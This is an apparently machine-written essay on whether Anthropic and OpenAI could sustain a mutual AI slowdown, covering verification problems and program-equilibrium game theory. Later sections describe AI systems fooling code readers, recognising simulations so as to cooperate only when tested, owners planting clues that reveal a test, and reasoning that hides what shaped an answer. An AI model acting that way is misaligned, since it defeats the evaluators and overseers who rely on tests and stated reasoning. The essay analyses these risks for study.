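The two companies are unlikely to get an antitrust exemption soon. Senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). On 20 September, however, Stan reported the plaintiffs' argument that no waiver existed. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of such requests. He was giving a personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for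 AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

### What a rival can see

On 30 November, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The reason, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), was to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,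 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

OpenAI can observe some of these steps much better than others.

| Anthropic's step | What OpenAI could see | What OpenAI must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in general releases | Whether new models go on sale | What Anthropic does with stronger models internally |
| Training delay of at least six weeks | Perhaps a later release | That Anthropic had planned to start in November, and that it did not |
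| 14-day wait | Almost nothing | When each model was ready, and what staff then did with it |
| Reassigned researchers | Some job titles, publications and remarks by former staff | What the researchers work on |
| Embedded evaluators | Who they are and what they publish | That they have full access and can report freely |

The delay is hard to verify even in hindsight, because OpenAI never saw the original schedule. A company could announce a delay to a training run it was not ready to start anyway. If the next model comes out late, the cause could be the pause, a chip shortage or a failed experiment. Anthropic has some reason to tell the truth, since investors can sue a publicly traded company for misleading them. Employees who move between the companies may also reveal a false claim.

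The pause in releases is the easiest step to observe, but it could make everything else harder to monitor. Companies learn how capable a rival's models are mostly by using them. If Anthropic stops releasing its best models, OpenAI loses this evidence and may overestimate them. A pause also does not stop a company from using its strongest model to build the next one, which is what worries Amodei most.

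How much this matters depends on how fast the race is. Suppose the deal has a 20 percent chance each month of becoming irrelevant, perhaps because one company pulls decisively ahead. The monthly discount factor is then at most 0.8, and with the standard payoffs, the deal fails if a breach goes unanswered for more than about three months. A company could easily train a model in secret for longer than that before a rival saw any product of it.

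### How much the steps cost

A signal is more convincing if an insincere company would be unwilling to send it. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so its investors seem to have been less worried. They may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that a more careful company was a better investment. Either way, their reaction may make it easier for OpenAI to do something similar.

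Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, tried to estimate how much time the steps would gain. According to Lifland, their model projects that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The estimate assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so staff can keep improving algorithms and running smaller experiments. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

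The 14-day wait would do more if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, since it would apply again to each new model, whereas a training delay happens only once. The forecasters project that it would postpone full automation of that research by about 2 weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the projected delays are about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Those figures rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All are medians of very wide distributions, so the ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the numbers.

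If the forecasters are roughly right, the step that would slow progress more is also the one a rival is least able to see. The training delay was a low-risk first move of the kind Schelling recommended. Anthropic stood to lose little if OpenAI did not respond, so OpenAI learned little about how much Anthropic was willing to give up. Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators in September, before Anthropic announced the delay, and his promise did not cover training schedules.

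Besides retaliation, Amodei is counting on what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them. After a few people do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Two superpowers have nothing like this, because their weapons scientists cannot choose between them. But recruits can only reward practices they know about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. He further objects that Anthropic pulls others towards better practices by staying near the front, which pushes everyone to race faster.

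### What the two have done together

Anthropic and OpenAI have cooperated on narrower matters. In early summer 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

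Each company had to relax some safeguards for the other's testers, but neither had to give up any research or reveal how it trained its models. Each could also tell at once whether it had received the promised access, and that access was easy to withdraw. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said safety testing could continue.

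The cryptographic weaknesses that the two companies announced in their joint statement of 5 December 2026 were much more dangerous. Each company made its discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. Both plan to move their systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, earlier than previously planned.

Withholding the methods requires little enforcement, because a company that published them would expose itself along with everyone else, and everyone would know which company had done it. Outsiders can partly check the move to new standards, because anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which encryption they offer. It would be much harder to detect a company secretly using the weaknesses, but the government knows about them and could investigate. The companies did not promise to stop the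 research that had led to the discoveries.

A limit on capabilities would be more demanding than either of these arrangements, because each company would have to keep forgoing something valuable where the other could not check. They could extend the 2025 exercise to unreleased models, which would show each company whether the other had suddenly moved ahead. But in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that knew more about each other's capabilities took greater risks. It would be better for the evaluators to see the results and report only whether a model had exceeded the agreed limit.

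### Competitors outside the pair

The two companies are also less dominant than the superpowers were. If both halved their pace, a competitor three months behind that continued at full speed would catch up in six months. Amodei puts Chinese models up to 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and at that distance a Chinese company would need one to two years. These figures may be too pessimistic, because followers learn from the leaders' products and so might slow down somewhat too.

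A deal between two companies would therefore benefit Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and Chinese developers, which could win customers and staff while the pair held back. Huamani reports that the leaders of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with Amodei's September proposals. If their companies joined, other American companies would gain less by staying out. But cheats are harder to identify and punish in a larger group. A larger agreement would also look more like a cartel, and it would still leave out China. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips for that reason, while also seeking coordination with Beijing.

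Lifland doubts that a purely American slowdown could last long enough to make the risks very small. He thinks that would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

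### Whether the calls are self-serving

Ferguson suspects that AI companies want regulation to keep out new competitors and an exemption so that they can stop competing with each other. The Trump administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agreed to slow down could spend less on each new model and keep their customers. Amodei himself wrote in his September essay that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

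Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is not acting only out of self-interest. Amodei's embedded evaluators would work at frontier companies, so a small start-up would not have to admit any until it caught up. Mowshowitz also quotes him as arguing that companies that obey a safety law should remain liable for harm they cause, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company interested only in protecting itself would more likely ask for the opposite. Not all critics think Anthropic is asking for too much, either. Nolan describes growing criticism from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally.

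A pact that raised both companies' profits would be easier to sustain, because each would lose more by ending it, but regulators would have more reason to suspect it. The companies could partly address this suspicion by letting an outside evaluator confirm that they spent the extra time on safety work, and by limiting the pact to a measure clearly related to danger, such as the waiting period. Lifland prefers a cap on the computation that companies use for AI research. A cap would suit rivals because they can check a quantity of computation more easily than they can agree on whether a model is safe enough.

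## AI systems that can read each other's code

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, like governments, can read a rival's announcements but cannot directly observe what it intends. However, a rival could in principle read a program's instructions before deciding what to do. If two rivals handed a decision to AI systems, each system might inspect the other's code and cooperate only if it found that the other would cooperate too. The deal could then hold even if the rivals interacted only once and had no later chance to retaliate.

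Game theorists model AI systems that can read each other's code by having each player submit a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code, then chooses restraint or breach, which they call cooperating and defecting. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz rediscovered it and named the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

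With the standard payoffs, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. The deal therefore holds however impatient the players are, because the penalty comes in the same round as the breach. It also holds however large the temptation payoff is, because a player who submits a different program never receives that payoff.

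Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, much like the one for repeated games. Players can reach a set of average payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if they can produce those payoffs by some choice of actions, with each player randomising independently if necessary, and each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. That minimum is 1 in the standard game. Each program contains the agreed plan and a punishment for each player, and it carries out the punishment if it reads a program that differs from itself.

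The theorem again allows lopsided deals. If A's program cooperates 60 percent of the time and B's always cooperates, A averages 3.8 and B 1.8. B still has no better option, because any other program would bring it at most 1.

Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, gave two examples in a podcast interview, *49* (Filan, 2026). An extra space in one program is enough to make both defect. Both also defect if one program says "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other says "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect", although the two instructions mean the same thing.

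Two rivals who are already negotiating could agree on the exact text, so this is less of a problem for them than for strangers. But neither could then correct an error or improve its system without the other making the same change at the same time. A list of acceptable programs would help a little, but someone would have to examine each new version before adding it.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

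A sturdier program responds to what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied one called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If FairBot finds a proof, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its logic is sound, because it cooperates only after proving that the other side will.

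The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's choice, so the search looks circular, and mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that they cooperate. Under the theorem, a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove a statement X if it can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true". This condition is hard to meet, because a formal system generally cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable, but it holds when X is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

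1. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose X had a proof. Each FairBot would then be able to find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each FairBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds such a proof. So if X has a proof, X is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 follow from the text of the two programs, so the formal system can prove the sentence "if X has a proof, then X is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove X.
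6. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The programs' cooperation depends on which proof they search for. If each program searched for a proof that the other defects, and defected if it found one, both would defect by the same argument.

Barasz and colleagues allow an unlimited search for proofs, which no real computer could carry out. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch showed that programs that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The two programs' limits need not be equal. FairBots can also cooperate if they are written in different programming languages.

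FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, scoring 3 when it could safely have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot would therefore defect against a side that was too trusting, so two rivals who want restraint might reasonably prefer FairBot.

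### Simulating the other side

A program could also find out what the other will do by running it. But if each program starts by running the other, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

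When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations has a chance ε of stopping at each level, so it will eventually stop. If ε is 0.1, it runs nine simulations on average before stopping. The program at the bottom of the chain cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up the chain, so both programs always cooperate.

A larger ε saves computing time but makes the program easier to exploit. Against a rival that always defects, it cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects. With the standard payoffs, the rival gets

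5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is no more than the 3 from cooperating if ε is at most 1/2.

A rival can do better by defecting at random. Suppose it defects with probability d, and its choice in the simulation is independent of its real choice. The program then cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)d, and the rival's average payoff works out to

3 + 2d − (1 − ε)(3d + d²).

This is no more than 3 for every possible d only if ε is at most 1/3.

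| ε | Average number of simulations | Rival's payoff if it always defects | Rival's payoff if it defects 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 2.89 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 1.40 | 2.92 |
| 0.33 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.99 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 2.60 | 3.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.7 | 3.40 | 3.08 |

The simulating program has a more serious weakness when a breach is very profitable. One simulation is a single sample of the rival's behaviour, and a rival that defects one time in ten will usually cooperate in that sample. If the temptation payoff were 9 instead of 5, this rival would average about 3.3 at an ε of 0.1, and lowering ε would not stop it from gaining. FairBot avoids the problem because it cannot prove that such a rival will cooperate.

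*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that simulates a longer history of play. A random sequence that both sides can see determines how many earlier rounds it simulates, so the simulations still end. The program can then punish a defection anywhere in that history, as in a repeated game with a discount factor of 1 − ε. With a temptation payoff of 9, permanent punishment would deter defection if ε were at most 0.25. Two rivals could generate the random numbers with a coin-tossing protocol.

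The two sides need not choose the same method. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that FairBot and his own simulating program cooperate with each other. The simulating program always cooperates if FairBot does, so against FairBot it behaves like a copy of FairBot. The exception is the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which ends in mutual defection with all of the others.

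### Promises that depend on promises

People can also make commitments that depend on the other side's commitment. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching, and they reach a cooperative settlement in a single encounter.

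Such promises need careful wording. Two retailers might each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, but no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Two AI companies might each promise to delay a training run if the other does. Both promises are kept if both companies delay, but also if neither does. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment depend on the text of the other, not on the resulting action. The flexible lawyer, for example, looks at what kind of lawyer the other spouse has hired.

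Their folk theorem covers more deals than Tennenholtz's because it lets the players use a joint lottery. In one of their games, two players can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and 0 each if neither does. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. When the players randomise independently in the same way, they can average at most about 3.1 each. If they toss a coin that neither controls to decide who gives way, they average 5 each.

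### Racing to commit first

The ability to make firm commitments also creates a danger. Suppose two AI systems must divide 10 units of computing power, and neither gets anything unless they agree. If one irrevocably commits to demanding 9, the other can only choose between 1 and nothing. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both commit to 9, both get nothing.

A person who makes an extreme threat can usually back down, but a program's owner can write the threat into its code so that the program will carry it out. Each side is also under pressure to commit early, when it knows least about the other. If two systems are programmed to resist unfair demands whatever the consequences, but define fairness slightly differently, they could end up in a conflict that neither owner wanted.

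One remedy is to make extreme demands unprofitable. If a fair share is 5, a system can accept a demand for 9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. The side making the demand then expects slightly less than 5, so it gains nothing by committing early. This also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If one side sincerely believes its fair share is 5.5 and demands that much, talks break down only about 9 percent of the time.

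A second remedy is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the other's proposal and withdraw its own. This prevents some accidents, but each side may then try to be the last to revise its commitment.

The two sides could also agree to make conflict less destructive. They would bargain exactly as before, but if bargaining failed, they would simulate the conflict and honour the result instead of fighting. Both would be better off than in a real conflict. But the simulated loser might refuse to honour the result, so each side would still need a way to know that the other was bound by it.

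None of these remedies works in every case. They work best if both sides adopt them before either has made an extreme commitment, so two rivals have reason to discuss bargaining rules before they hand negotiations to AI systems.

### Who runs the programs

All these results assume that each side runs the code it shows the other. Tennenholtz has both players' programs run on a shared computer, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a newspaper or a legal body could check the retailers' advertisements. Without such a neutral party, a rival could publish a cooperative program and run a different one.

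The rivals could use a published hash to check that a file had not changed since they both examined it, but not that a machine was running it. For that, they would need hardware that both had inspected, such as the joint data centre that Harack and colleagues proposed. The program would also have to control the outcome. Tennenholtz notes that the computer may only select the actions and have no authority to carry them out. In that case, an owner could read the program's decision and then unplug it, so the program would not commit the owner to anything.

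Showing the code may also give a rival too much. Oesterheld told Filan that automated stock traders do not reveal their code to one another because trading is usually close to a zero-sum game, so revealing how a program works mainly helps competitors. For a leading AI company, showing the code would include sharing the model's weights, which would give the rival the model itself. A joint data centre could reduce this problem by running both systems and releasing only their decisions.

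Even perfectly readable code shows only how a system would respond to evidence, not whether the evidence is true. A program might reliably stop a training run when the rival exceeds a compute threshold, but it would still need information from monitors to detect the breach.

### Reading a neural network

FairBot needs to prove what the other program will do, which is feasible for some short programs with clear rules. Cooper and colleagues warn that such a proof may be difficult or impossible for a large neural network. No line of the network's code specifies when it will cooperate. Simulation avoids this problem because a program can run a network without analyzing how it works.

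Language models can already read ordinary code fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 percent with every name in the code scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

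As with monitoring, the accuracy needed depends on what a successful breach would gain. A hostile program that has probability f of passing as cooperative gets the temptation payoff T if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Deception then has a higher expected payoff than cooperation if f is above 2/(T − 1). With the standard payoffs, this limit is 50 percent, so a reader that mistook 12 percent of hostile programs for cooperative ones would be accurate enough. If T were 21, the limit would be 10 percent and the same reader would not be.

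The test also leaves out deliberate deception, because people wrote those 239 programs to play the game well, not to mislead a reader. A rival that knows how the other side reads code can keep changing its program until it passes. Code reading went badly in some early tournaments. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Oesterheld recalled another early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

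Even when a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the text can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. A rival that relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

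Two rivals could avoid some of these problems by keeping neural networks out of the decision. For example, a small conventional program could unlock a data centre only after receiving a signed report that the other side had kept its limits. Both sides could read the whole program and perhaps prove how it behaves. But it could only apply clear rules written in advance, so it could not judge an ambiguous breach.

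### Simulations and updates

A simulation is useful only if the simulated system behaves as it would in reality. Cooper and colleagues' programs cannot detect when they are being simulated. If they could, they might cooperate in simulation and defect in the real interaction.

Suppose a rival cooperates when it recognises that it is in a simulation, and otherwise always defects. Against Oesterheld's program with an ε of 0.1, the rival gains by cheating if it recognises more than about 44 percent of simulations, even with the standard payoffs. An AI system could easily reach that rate if it receives far more detail in real use than a simulation could reproduce. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

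Realistic simulations could give an AI system a reason to cooperate. If the system cannot tell whether a choice is real, it risks losing the other side's cooperation by defecting in a simulation. But to build the simulation, the other side needs access to the system and to the information it normally receives, which may include secrets. If the system's owner builds the simulation instead, the owner can add a clue that only the system would recognise, so that it knows the choice is not real.

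Companies often retrain or replace their models, so an inspection may describe a system that is no longer in use. The two sides could agree on one version to make a particular decision and require a new inspection before any change. This would be tolerable for a small program that controls a data centre, but much harder to accept for a company's main models, since each inspection would delay an improvement and show the rival that one was coming.

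### Language models in games with open code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote Python programs that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing. Between stages, each agent saw the results and its opponent's previous program, and could rewrite its own program. The researchers instructed some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

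The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. They attempted exploitation most often, while the cooperative agents mostly wrote defences. In a simulation where more successful types became more common, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over the whole population and remain stable. In a second game, in which players moved around a grid collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both other types.

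These results are weak evidence about cooperation in a single encounter, because the programs played ten rounds against each other and could retaliate without reading any code. The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the agents settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which AI systems that could see each other's strategies, and learned by trial and error, did not settle on cooperation.

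Glass tested a case closer to a single encounter by replacing code with short plain-English descriptions. One player has a sum of money and must either split it equally or keep it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and decides what the player with the money would do. Glass tried all 81 pairings of nine strategies, including each strategy with itself.

A strategy that shares only with players who would share with it scored highest. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last, because only the strategy that always shares gave it anything. When two copies of the winning strategy met, mutual sharing and mutual taking were both consistent with the instructions, and the model chose sharing without needing anything like Löb's theorem.

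Glass's game is easier than the prisoner's dilemma in two ways. First, players value each extra unit of money less than the one before, so receiving one share makes up for giving about five. Second, a single model interpreted every strategy, which made it a neutral judge. If each side used its own model to read the other's strategy, the two models might interpret the same sentence differently, and each side might suspect the other's model of bias.

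Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games have a similar limitation, because the same model, Kimi K2, wrote the programs for both sides. Cooperation between copies is a special case because two copies given the same problem will tend to reach the same decision, so each can reason that if it cooperates, the other probably will too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. It can work without either copy reading any code, although different instructions or random choices make the copies' decisions less likely to match.

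Rivals will usually have different models, trained on different data by companies that keep their methods secret. Neither model could then rely on the other reasoning the same way. Each would have to predict the behavior of a system whose developer had an incentive to make it look more cooperative than it was. A more useful experiment would give each side a model from a different developer, have the models interact only once, and pay each developer according to its own model's score.
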